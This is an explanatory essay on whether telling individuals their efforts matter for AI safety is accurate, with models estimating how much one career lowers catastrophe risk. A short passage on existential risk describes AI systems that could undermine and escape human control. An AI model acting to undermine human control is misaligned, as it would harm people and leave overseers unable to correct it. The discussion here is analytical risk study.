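# Is it accurate to tell individuals that their efforts matter for AI safety?

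## The claim and what is needed to judge it

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often hear that they can help make it safe by changing careers, giving money, writing to a politician or talking to friends. These are efficacy claims, or claims that a person's own actions can affect how AI turns out. Their accuracy depends on how dangerous AI is, who controls it, and some arithmetic that the claims usually leave out.

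A recent example is *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Wiblin addressed readers who fear a catastrophe but cannot switch to working on the problem full time, and suggested seven projects, beginning with candid conversations, social media posts and contact with elected representatives. He wrote that each person has a modest effect, but that the general public together can have an enormous one, "probably even larger than that of the AI companies".

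Wiblin argues that public concern could push governments to act. Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If it were, and politicians knew it, they would have a strong reason to act, because they dread being blamed for a disaster that voters had warned them about. This is an argument about what the public can do, which is a separate question from how much any single reader adds.

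### AI safety and existential risk

AI safety is work meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. It includes technical research on AI systems, government policy and public advocacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines safety more narrowly, as a property of an AI system that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. Claims that an individual's efforts matter are about the work, since that is what a person can join or support.

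An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster so severe that humanity could never recover its prospects. The main existential worry about AI is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for this outcome. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm.

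Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement affects efficacy claims because the size of a risk limits how much anyone can reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand, all AI safety work combined can lower it by at most one in a thousand. Efficacy claims also assume that the outcome is still open. Bengio and colleagues are fairly definite that the course of AI is not fixed and will depend on the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities, a list that includes individuals only as members of larger groups.

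### Who controls AI development

A small number of organisations make most of the decisions that bear directly on the danger. Training the strongest models takes enormous amounts of compute (the processing power of specialised chips), so the distribution of compute is a rough guide to who is in charge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute is available to five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and SpaceXAI about 600,000, with the others in between. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. This gives the owners some leverage too. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of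 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Compute is an imperfect measure of control, however. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Companies with a small share of compute can also build competitive models. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, yet *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the top American model led the top Chinese model by only 2.7% in March 2026. Outsiders also have trouble seeing the decisions that matter, since the largest companies increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their models and datasets.

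Governments hold the other part of the control but have mostly not used it. Wiblin argues that the US government would have little difficulty stopping a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if that were its top priority, which he acknowledges it is not yet. Only a few thousand experts have the know-how, and the necessary machines cost tens of billions of dollars, come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings at known locations. China would also have to agree to slow down, or give way to American inducements and threats. The American public would have to move its government to act, but is sceptical of it. In a survey that Lynch cites, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure among the countries surveyed.

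Most people can influence AI only indirectly. A voter's letter has to change what a politician does, the politician has to help change a law or treaty, and the new rules have to change what a company does. Someone who takes a job at an AI developer or in a ministry skips some of these steps, though usually not all.

### Who makes efficacy claims, and who hears them

The careers organization 80,000 Hours has traditionally addressed students and people ready to change jobs. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that people without a background in AI can move into useful roles within a couple of months. His suggestions for donors included METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which he said had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two per quarter. He recommended that everyone else spread ideas and build political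 support for a pause.

That last audience is large. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February 2026 survey in which 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow.

Some claims that individuals' efforts matter come from people with other worries about AI. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026), a professor at King's College London, urges readers to resist the feeling that they cannot push back. Her concerns include the people who mine the raw materials, live near data centres or have AI used on them without their consent. She objects to the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts, because she thinks it hides the human decisions behind technology. But the fact that people make these decisions does not show that any given reader has a say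 in them, and Devlin herself reports people's frustration at having none. *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026) argues that humanity cannot rely on a handful of companies to prevent a catastrophe. This does not show that any one person's help would be effective either, even though help from other people may be necessary.

Many of these messages address a feeling of helplessness, and they may well relieve it. Todd told Qureshi that he feels a bit less stressed when he believes he is doing his part, but his relief is not evidence about AI. He also said that a lot can be done "at the margin" to make a good outcome significantly more likely, which is a claim about the world that could be true or false. An efficacy claim may inspire people even if it is false, or discourage them even if it is true. The question here is whether such claims are accurate, and judging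 that takes three tools.

### Counterfactual difference

The counterfactual difference a person makes is the gap between what happens if they act and what would have happened if they had not. Suppose a surgeon saves 30 lives over her career. Had she chosen another job, the next applicant would have taken her place and saved 27. Her patients have her to thank for 30 lives, but the counterfactual difference she makes at the hospital is three. (A complete account would add whatever the other applicant went on to do instead.)

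Subtracting what would have happened anyway can greatly shrink a famous achievement and still leave a very large one. 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* describes David Nalin, an American physiologist who showed that cholera patients could recover without a drip by drinking a solution of glucose and salt. The treatment has saved more than 50 million lives, or about 1.25 million a year over 40 years. Someone else would no doubt have found it eventually. If Nalin brought it forward by five months, his counterfactual difference is 5/12 of 1.25 million, or roughly 500,000 lives, about 1% of the total. The five months is a guess, and 80,000 Hours warns that the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

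### Expected value

Nobody knows in advance what an action will achieve, but we can estimate its expected value by multiplying each possible result by its probability and adding these up. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a 90% chance of helping 100 people is worth roughly the same as a certainty of helping 90. Bad results count as negative. If a project has a 60% chance of helping 100 people, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of harming 50 people to the same degree, its expected value is 60 − 5, or 55 people helped.

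An expected value need not be a possible outcome. An act with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives saved, but it will save either 5,000 lives or none.

For AI safety the useful quantity combines this tool with the previous one:

expected difference = (probability of catastrophe without the act − probability with it) × the harm a catastrophe would do

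Suppose that one person's work lowers the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.9999%, a change of one in a million. About eight billion people are alive, so the work would save an expected 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. Both percentages are invented, and the result depends strongly on the size of the change in risk, which nobody can observe. If the change were one in a billion, the work would save an expected eight lives.

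### Marginal and average effect

The average effect of a group's members is the group's total effect divided by its size. The marginal effect is what one more person adds. If four doctors at a clinic treat 1,000 patients a year and a fifth raises the total to 1,040, the average is 208 patients per doctor, but the fifth doctor's marginal effect is 40. Someone deciding whether to join a group needs to know the marginal effect.

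Greg Lewis, a doctor who worked with 80,000 Hours, studied a real counterpart to this example. He compared the burden of ill health in different countries with their number of doctors. Ill health falls steeply with the first doctors, and the curve is nearly flat beyond about 150 doctors per 100,000 people. The UK has about 320. Lewis estimated that an average UK doctor adds about 100 years of healthy life over a whole career, or about three lives at 30 years each. This estimate accounts for the flattening of the curve, the other staff and equipment that medicine needs, and the fact that a new medical student usually takes someone else's place. He thought the true figure was unlikely to be more than ten times higher. Countries with more doctors also tend to have more money, better food and cleaner water, so the steep part of the curve probably overstates the effect of doctors. Correcting for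 that would lower the estimate further.

A marginal effect can also exceed the average. If a town has an anaesthetist, nurses and an operating theatre but no surgeon, a surgeon who moves there makes all of them more useful.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to risk in their glossary, where they define the marginal risk of an AI model as the risk that its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

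Wiblin's remark about the public concerns people's combined effect, from which we can calculate only an average effect per person. If 100 million people acting together prevented a catastrophe that would have killed eight billion, the average would be 80 lives saved per person. Someone deciding whether to join them learns little from that average, because joining would save no one if the movement would succeed anyway, and far more than 80 people if it were one supporter short.

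### The puzzle

Efficacy claims about AI are hard to judge because the stakes are very large and one person's influence is very small. The verdict seems to depend on which of the two one considers first.

Starting from the stakes, "your efforts matter" looks obviously true. On the invented figures above, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of extinction is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, more than 2,000 times what Lewis estimated for a doctor's entire career, and few people would tell a doctor that her efforts do not matter. History also has cases of one person at a decisive point. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report an apparent American missile attack, judging it a computer error, and 80,000 Hours credits him with avoiding perhaps a billion deaths. (Even there, the size of the difference depends on what another officer would have done on the same shift.)

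Judged by how much influence one person has, the claim looks obviously false. Petrov was on duty in the command bunker, and almost nobody who reads an article about AI risk is in a comparable position. Without any one reader's letter, donation or even career, the same companies would in all likelihood train the same models and the same governments would pass the same laws. With a one-in-a-million chance of changing the final outcome, a person's work will almost certainly leave it unchanged.

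People who reason in the first way can agree on every number with people who reason in the second, but they disagree about what it takes for an effort to matter. In ordinary use, "you can make a difference" has several senses, some much easier to satisfy than others.

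## What "you can make a difference" can mean

Suppose someone urges a reader to write to a politician because the letter can make a difference to some result, such as a vote on an AI bill. Let d be the chance that the letter changes the result for the better, and h the chance that it changes the result for the worse. The claim then has at least five readings:

- Possibility reading: an effect is possible. This is true if d is greater than zero.
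- Contribution reading: the act is a real part of what brings the result about. This is true if the good result happens and the act is one of its causes, even if the result would have happened anyway.
- Expected-value reading: the act is worth a lot once its chance of success is multiplied by the stakes. This is true if (d − h) × the value of the result exceeds some benchmark, such as the cost of the act or the good that the person could do in the same time.
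- Likely-effect reading: the act will probably change something noticeable. This is true if d is more than one half for a result that people would notice.
- Collective reading: the claim is about everyone addressed, acting together. This is true if the result would be better if they all acted than if none of them did.

The same facts can make some readings true and others false. In the earlier invented example, the work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. The possibility reading is then true and the likely-effect reading is false. The expected-value reading is true by most benchmarks, since the work saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the work also had a two-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, its expected value would be negative, but the possibility reading would still be true.

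Some people who tell individuals they can make a difference mean it in the expected-value sense. 80,000 Hours' *What is social impact?* tentatively defines making a difference as promoting total expected wellbeing, impartially and over the long term. An act can meet that definition even if it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Causing a result without changing it

The contribution reading depends on what counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* counts an act as a cause, roughly, if the result would have depended on it had some other things been different. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If five of the voters had switched sides, each of the other six votes would have been decisive. This holds for any five voters, so all 11 votes are causes. The more obvious test is whether the result would have happened without the act, but it gives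 the odd answer that none of the votes was a cause, since the candidate would have won without any one of them.

Chockler and Halpern also give each cause a degree of responsibility, which is not meant as a moral judgement:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

An act that is a cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would make the result depend on the act. Each winning voter has a degree of 1/6 in an 11–0 election, 1/501 in a 1001–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election. Acts that are not causes have a degree of zero. In another example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw has a degree of zero because it is not a cause, even though it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

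People often cannot know in advance whether their act will be a cause. Chockler and Halpern deal with this by taking the expected degree of responsibility. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The same can apply to research. If ten teams each try a different way of controlling AI and exactly one way will work, a team with no idea which it is has an expected degree of responsibility of 1/10.

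A person can also help cause a good result and still leave things worse than they would have been. 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference*, an early post the organisation has since marked as out of date, describes someone who pushes paramedics aside to give first aid to an injured parent. The first aid saves the parent's life but causes permanent spinal damage, and the parent would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them. The person made a difference to the parent's survival in the contribution sense, but the counterfactual difference they made was the spinal damage.

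### "Can", "a difference" and "you"

The wording of an efficacy claim gives little indication of which reading applies. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She is right if she means that it can happen, but not clearly right if she means that she is able to do it, because on their account ability is a kind of guarantee that a person will succeed if they try. Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, instead explains ability as success that depends on the person and not on luck or outside circumstances. Santorio also finds that being able to do something implies that it can happen, but not the reverse.

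On the possibility reading, "can" means only that something could happen. If "can" means ability, the claim is stronger, but its truth depends on what the person is supposed to be able to do. For example, almost anyone is able to sign a petition and so be part of its success if it succeeds, but hardly anyone is able to make a government adopt it.

Even ability has a weak sense, in which people can do something without knowing how. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, so in one sense she can open the safe. Schwarz calls this reading trivial. Similarly, there may be a sequence of words that would persuade a president to negotiate an AI treaty. Anyone with a keyboard could type it, but nobody knows what it is.

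Listeners tend to take "can" to mean that something is likely, not just possible. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to write sentences about products whose performance varies. For laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people typically wrote that a battery can last 3.5 hours, which is an extreme and therefore unlikely outcome. But in a further experiment, people took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. A speaker who truthfully says "you can make a difference", meaning only that it is possible, may therefore leave a listener with the false belief that it is likely. Filkukova and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, also found that people generally rated positive claims containing "can" as more persuasive than the corresponding numerical frequencies. Both sets of experiments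 used consumer products, so the effects could be weaker or stronger for claims about AI.

"A difference" is also vague. An email to a ministry may be certain to raise the number of emails it has received from 4,000 to 4,001, but nobody would notice that difference, so it does not make the likely-effect reading true.

Finally, English "you" can mean one person or everyone listening. "You moved the car" may be true of ten people together and false of each of them. Ludwig (2017) describes such sentences as ambiguous between a collective reading and a distributive one, which applies to each person separately. Listeners do not always choose the reading the speaker intended. In *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*, "you" was meant to refer to people in general, but 38% of participants who saw the informal Spanish "you" and 20% of those who saw the formal one took it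 to mean only themselves. The proportions may differ in English, which has one word for all of these. Wiblin avoided the problem by describing the public's effect and the individual's effect separately.

### Intermediate and final results

Each reading also depends on which result the speaker has in mind. It could be an intermediate result, such as a politician's vote, a research paper or a friend's opinion, or the final result, which is whether a catastrophe happens. A conversation might have a 60% chance of changing a friend's opinion about AI but almost no chance of changing whether a catastrophe happens, so the likely-effect reading would be true only if the speaker means the friend's opinion.

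To estimate the chance that an action prevents a catastrophe, we multiply the chances of each step along the way. Suppose that a letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing a politician's vote, that the vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether a bill passes, and that the bill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The letter then has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe by this route. These figures are invented, but each uncertain step in any such chain shrinks the chance. The letter may also help by other routes, such as encouraging a colleague of the politician, and these add to the total chance.

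Intermediate results are much easier to observe. A researcher can see that her paper exists and would not exist without her, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. If no developer ever uses the paper, it probably did not. Some intermediate results are good in themselves; for example, a friend may be glad to understand AI better. But the claim that someone's efforts matter for AI safety is accurate only if those efforts have some connection to the final result.

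### Four cases

The readings are easier to compare in cases where we can fix all the facts.

1. Ten million people each buy a $2 lottery ticket, and one of them will win $5 million. Someone tells a ticket holder, "You can win."
2. Ten people push a car that eight could move. Before they start, each has a 10% chance of slipping, independently of the others. In the event nobody slips, and the car moves.
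3. Twelve jurors vote to acquit an innocent defendant, under a rule that requires them to be unanimous. The other 11 would vote to acquit whatever the twelfth did.
4. A backup surgeon is on duty for an operation. There is a 2% chance that the main surgeon will be unable to operate, in which case the patient will die without the backup. The hospital never calls her.

The table judges the contribution reading by what actually happened and the others by what one could expect beforehand.

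| Case | Possibility | Contribution | Expected-value | Likely-effect | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket holder | True | True only of the winner | False | False | True that one of them will win |
| One of ten pushing a car | True | True | True | False | True |
| Juror | True | True | True | True | True |
| Backup surgeon | True | False | True | False | True |

The lottery ticket is worth 50 cents in expectation, less than its price, so the expected-value reading is false. If the prize were $30 million, the ticket would be worth $3 and that reading would be true, although the holder would be no more likely to win. The collective reading is true because one of the ticket holders is certain to win, but together they pay $20 million for a $5 million prize. The claim is probably false in the ability sense of "can". *Ability, control, and chance* (Schwarz 2021) suggests that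 a person is able to win the lottery with a ticket only if it is the winning ticket.

In the second case, a given person's push determines whether the car moves only if exactly seven of the other nine keep pushing, which has a probability of 36 × 0.9⁷ × 0.1², or about 17%. This is too low for the likely-effect reading but high enough to make a little effort worthwhile. Since nobody in fact slips, the car would still have moved if any one of the ten had stopped. Each person is still a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because two others would have to stop before the result depended on that person.

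For the juror, every reading is true. If she had voted to convict, there would have been no verdict. The same could be said to all 12 jurors if each would have voted to acquit regardless of the rest. If ten votes were enough, her degree of responsibility would fall from 1 to 1/3 and the likely-effect reading would be false. Even under the unanimity rule, her vote may not have changed the final outcome. A second jury might have acquitted the defendant anyway, in which case her vote spared him a second trial but did not keep him out of prison.

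The backup surgeon is like Billy, whose rock arrived too late. She takes no part in the operation and so no part in its success, but her presence saves 0.02 lives in expectation. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) argue in *Reasons for action* that people have a reason to act when acting makes a good outcome more secure, which seems to describe what she does. Her case also shows that it matters whether "your efforts" means one act or many. If she is on duty for 100 such operations, each patient is a separate chance to save someone. The chance that the hospital needs her at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, so the likely-effect reading becomes true of her work as a whole. Efforts to prevent a single catastrophe add up more slowly. A hundred acts that each lower its probability by one in a million together lower it by only one in 10,000.

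### What would make each reading true of AI safety

The possibility reading needs almost no evidence, because it is false only when d is exactly zero, as when a letter arrives after the vote it was meant to influence. Nefsky argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that some acts in large groups also have no chance of making a difference, though they may still help. Outside such cases, the possibility reading is true of nearly everything a person might do. Even someone who works in a shoe shop might mention AI to a customer who is a senator. Because the reading is true whether d is one in ten or one in ten trillion, it gives a person no reason to choose AI safety over the shoe shop, or one AI safety project over another.

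To support the contribution reading, someone would have to show that the good result will happen and that the act will be among its causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) points out that whether an act is a cause depends on one's model of the situation. A letter can be a cause of a law if legislators take account of their mail, but not if their aides throw it away unread. A real contribution may also be extremely small. If 100 million people supported a treaty and 60 million would have been enough, each supporter's degree of responsibility would be about one in 40 million.

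The collective reading requires evidence that the people addressed could change the result if they all acted. It can be true even if most of them do nothing.

Establishing the likely-effect reading requires naming a noticeable result and showing that the act changes it more often than not. Experiments can't test this for human extinction, but they can for some intermediate results, for example by sending letters to some politicians and not to others.

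The expected-value reading requires an estimate of d − h for the final result, after allowing for what other people would have done. A small effect can meet a demanding benchmark. With eight billion lives at stake, an AI safety career that lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 2.7 billion would save about three lives in expectation, as many as Lewis's average UK doctor.

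## Estimates of how much one AI safety career lowers the risk

Nobody can observe how much one person's career changes the chance of an AI catastrophe, so anyone who wants a figure has to build a model. Several people have done so since 2022, usually to help themselves or others choose a career. Their models are short enough to check by hand, and most of them can be reduced to three quantities multiplied together:

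chance that one career prevents a catastrophe = risk of catastrophe × share of that risk that a doubling of the field's work would remove × fraction of a doubling that one person supplies

Suppose that the risk is 10%, that 1,100 people work in the field, and that doubling their number would remove 5% of the risk. One more person supplies about 1/760 of a doubling, which is more than 1/1,100 because, with diminishing returns, the first recruits towards a doubling count for more than the last. That person therefore lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.05 × 1/760, or about 1 in 150,000. An older online calculator asked its users for the same three numbers. Its makers expected its results to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude, so a result could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

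### A model with diminishing returns

Three models from 2023 give their results in microdooms, or one-in-a-million changes in the probability of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, as in the earlier example.

In one of these models, each new worker adds less than the one before. Let N be the number of people working on AI safety, N* an ideal number, and A the amount by which a workforce of the ideal size would lower the probability of catastrophe. The reduction that N people achieve is

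R(N) = A × ln N / ln N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(N + 1) − ln N is very close to 1/N, one more person adds about

A / (N × ln N*)

The 2023 calculation used A = 20 percentage points, N = 350 and N* = 100,000. One more career then averts 0.2 / (350 × 11.51), or just under 50 microdooms (the published figure is 49). That is about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A is an absolute reduction, for example from 70% to 50%, so this value makes sense only for someone who thinks the risk is at least 20%.

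In a logarithmic model, every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same amount. Going from one worker to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings, so each doubling lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, whether it adds one person or 50,000. The first 350 people, less than 1% of the ideal workforce, provide half of the total benefit, or about 10 percentage points. They lower the risk by an average of 291 microdooms each, nearly six times as much as the next person would.

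This shape follows from a simple view of the problem, in which preventing a catastrophe takes a definite but unknown amount of work. Past projects give little guidance about the amount, since they range from the law of gravitation, which took one person, to the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000. Someone might therefore assume that each doubling of the workforce is equally likely to be the one that makes it large enough, so the chance of success grows with the logarithm of N. One more person then changes the outcome only if the field would otherwise have fallen short by exactly one, which has a probability of about 16 in a million in a field of 1,100.

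The ideal size of the workforce hardly affects the estimate. With 1,100 workers, raising the ideal from 10,000 to a million lowers the estimate from 20 microdooms to 13. The other two inputs matter much more, since halving A or doubling N halves the estimate.

### How many people work on AI safety

The number of workers is the easier of those two inputs to check. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* put it at about 400 for January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, and very roughly another 800 in complementary roles. With the other input held fixed, varying the number of workers across that interval gives a range of 17 to 87 microdooms.

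A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. With that total, the model gives about 16 microdooms, or 1 in 63,000. A message that accurately described a newcomer's effect in 2023 would therefore have overstated it threefold by 2025, even if the danger and the newcomer were the same.

The 2025 count is rough. Its compiler made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its website, LinkedIn page and publications. The count lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there thought 18 was closer. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It also includes one organisation twice. More importantly, it leaves out people who work on safety at organisations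 that do not describe themselves as AI safety organisations. For this reason, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* suggests that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems will seek power. With 3,000 workers, the model gives about 6 microdooms, or 1 in 170,000.

No comparable count seems to exist for 2026. If the technical side grew by another 21% and the rest by 30%, as in previous years, the total would have reached about 1,400 people by September 2026, which gives 13 microdooms. Growth may have been faster, because training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. The leading companies seem to employ only a small part of this workforce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated their staffing and concluded that the people focused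 on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Some critics think that most people in the field do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, because they work on making products behave well. If only 200 of the 1,100 do useful work, a newcomer who does useful work averts 87 microdooms instead of 16. But a newcomer with the same odds as everyone else has only a 200 in 1,100 chance of doing useful work, so the expected figure is still 16.

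None of the models accounts for the use of AI in safety research, which 80,000 Hours notes is already heavy. If AI makes every researcher equally more productive, one person still supplies the same fraction of a doubling, and the estimate does not change. If AI does the work of additional researchers, N is larger than the number of people, and each person adds less.

### A straight line and a skewed spread

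In the simplest of the 2023 models, which is linear, everyone who joins the field lowers the risk by the same amount. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 percentage points, each new person averts 0.1 / 9,650, or about 10 microdooms. The figure stays at 10 as the field grows because the model doesn't include diminishing returns.

The remaining model assumes that the 350 people already in the field together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that the most effective 10% of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average is then 0.1 / 350, or 286 microdooms per person. The median is 31, and the 90th percentile is 269. The average is higher than both because a few people at the top pull it up.

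In plain odds, the three models look like this:

| Model | Microdooms | Chance of preventing a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, 350 workers | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Diminishing returns, 1,100 workers | 16 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Diminishing returns, 3,000 workers | 6 | 1 in 170,000 |
| Straight line | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Skewed, average worker | 286 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Skewed, 90th percentile | 269 | 1 in 3,700 |
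| Skewed, median worker | 31 | 1 in 32,000 |
| Skewed, 10th percentile | 14 | 1 in 71,000 |

Even at the highest figure, there is a 99.97% chance that the career makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. The likely-effect reading, when applied to preventing a catastrophe, is therefore false in every row, even for people who spend their whole careers on the problem.

The average of 286 microdooms overstates a typical newcomer's effect for two reasons. First, the impact is heavily skewed, with 35 people accounting for nine of the ten percentage points, or about 2,600 microdooms each, and the other 315 accounting for the remaining point, or about 32 each. The published percentiles do not quite fit this split. A Pareto distribution, the usual curve for such lopsided quantities, would put the median at about 25 microdooms and the 90th percentile at about 118, which makes the average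 even less typical. Second, the average covers everything the field has achieved, including early progress that a newcomer arrives too late to make, so it is not the marginal effect of adding one more person.

We can roughly combine the two corrections. The diminishing-returns model gives 16 microdooms for one more person in a field of 1,100, and the median worker in the skewed model has about 11% of the average effect, so a typical newcomer would avert about 1.7 microdooms, or 1 in 580,000. This is well below any figure in the table, even though it uses the same optimistic assumption that a large enough workforce could lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

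The average is still the right figure for some purposes. Someone who has no idea how good they will be at the work can treat themselves as a random draw from the field, so their expected impact is the average, not the median. The average also applies to an organisation that persuades a thousand people to change careers, provided that they resemble the people already in the field. But most individuals have some idea of how good they will be. Someone who has published research and can get into a leading doctoral programme has better prospects than someone without those advantages. As people learn how they compare with others, most should lower their estimate, and a few should raise it by a lot.

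The split of 90% and 10% is an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement is an old study of Norwegian universities, in which the most productive half of researchers accounted for almost 85% of publications, and about a fifth of the staff produced half of them. This is much less unequal than the assumed split. But publication counts may be a poor guide to who prevents a catastrophe, because they give a paper that solves the problem the same weight as one that nobody reads.

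### A student's estimate from 2026

All three of these models start from a large risk. If the risk is smaller, there are fewer microdooms to avert. In a forecasting tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the tournament's experts put it at 3%. A risk of 0.38% is 3,800 microdooms. Even if 1,100 people eliminated it completely, they would avert an average of only 3.5 microdooms each. In the diminishing-returns model, with A set to the whole 0.38%, one more person would avert 0.3 microdooms.

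In April 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that an AI safety career was worth at least as much as donating $5.1 million a year to the charities GiveWell recommends. Those charities save lives cheaply in poor countries, and the student's assumptions were meant to be sceptical. The student compared the career with donations because the alternative was to start a business in order to give money away.

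The main assumptions were these:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
2. The student would graduate in May 2029 and have about 3.6 years to work before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, after which human research would no longer matter.
3. New researchers produce 30% of the field's average output in each of their first two years and 70% in the next two. The 3.6 years are then worth 1.7 years of average work, out of a total of about 15,000 for the whole field.
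4. Each doubling of the field's total work removes 5% of the risk.
5. After allowing for replaceability, 30% of the contribution counts.
6. A catastrophe would cost about 90 billion lives, including future generations.
7. GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

Adding 1.7 years to 15,000 increases the field's work by about 0.011%, or 0.000164 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 5% and by 0.75% gives a chance of 0.000000061, or about 1 in 16 million, that the student's career prevents a catastrophe. Counting only 30% of that chance, to allow for replaceability, leaves about 1 in 54 million.

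The published total does not match these inputs. A 1 in 54 million chance of saving 90 billion people equals about 1,700 lives saved in expectation, or $6.6 million at $4,000 per life. The student's total for the whole career was $13.6 million, about twice as much, and rounding does not explain the difference. Spread over 3.6 years, that is $3.8 million a year. The student then raised this to $5.1 million, reasoning that donations are worth only 74% of their usual value when advanced AI may soon either solve poverty or kill the people the donations saved. The same steps applied to $6.6 million give an equivalent donation of about $2.5 million a year.

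The first assumption contained a larger mistake. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student published a correction but could not say where 0.75% had come from, and thought it had probably gone unchecked while the AI model Claude was helping to find sources. The student had also given a wrong date for the group's forecast of artificial general intelligence.

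Replacing 0.75% with 25% multiplies the result by 33. Before allowing for replaceability, the chance rises from 1 in 16 million to about 1 in 490,000, or 2 microdooms. After allowing for it, the chance is about 1 in 1.6 million. The equivalent donation rises from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. The student left the original text unchanged, warned that other numbers might be wrong too, and now endorses the estimate only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The 0.75% figure can still serve that purpose because it lies between the superforecasters' figure and the experts', though it isn't Samotsvety's view.

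The correction also helps explain why this estimate and the 2023 one differ. Before it, the diminishing-returns model for 1,100 workers gave a chance about 260 times higher than the student's bare figure. A factor of 32 came from the benefit of a doubling, which was 1.2 percentage points in the 2023 model and 0.0375 points (5% of 0.75%) in the student's. The remaining factor of 8 came from the size of the contribution. The 2023 model adds one full member to the workforce, while the student adds a few years of junior work to everything the field will have done. With a risk of 25%, a doubling is worth 1.25 points in the student's model, almost the same as in 2023, so only the factor of 8 remains. The two assumptions about the benefit of a doubling agree by coincidence, which does not make either more credible.

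### Dividing the total by the number of people

Two other estimates divide the effect of the whole field by the number of people in it. The earlier one, from 2022, is a table showing what an AI safety career is worth under a range of opinions about AI and the long-term future. One input is a 10% chance that the research community averts disaster when AI would otherwise turn out badly. The author divided this by the expected number of researchers and concluded that AI safety work looks unimportant only to people who hold an unusual set of confident beliefs: that the field will be well staffed, that its work is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway.

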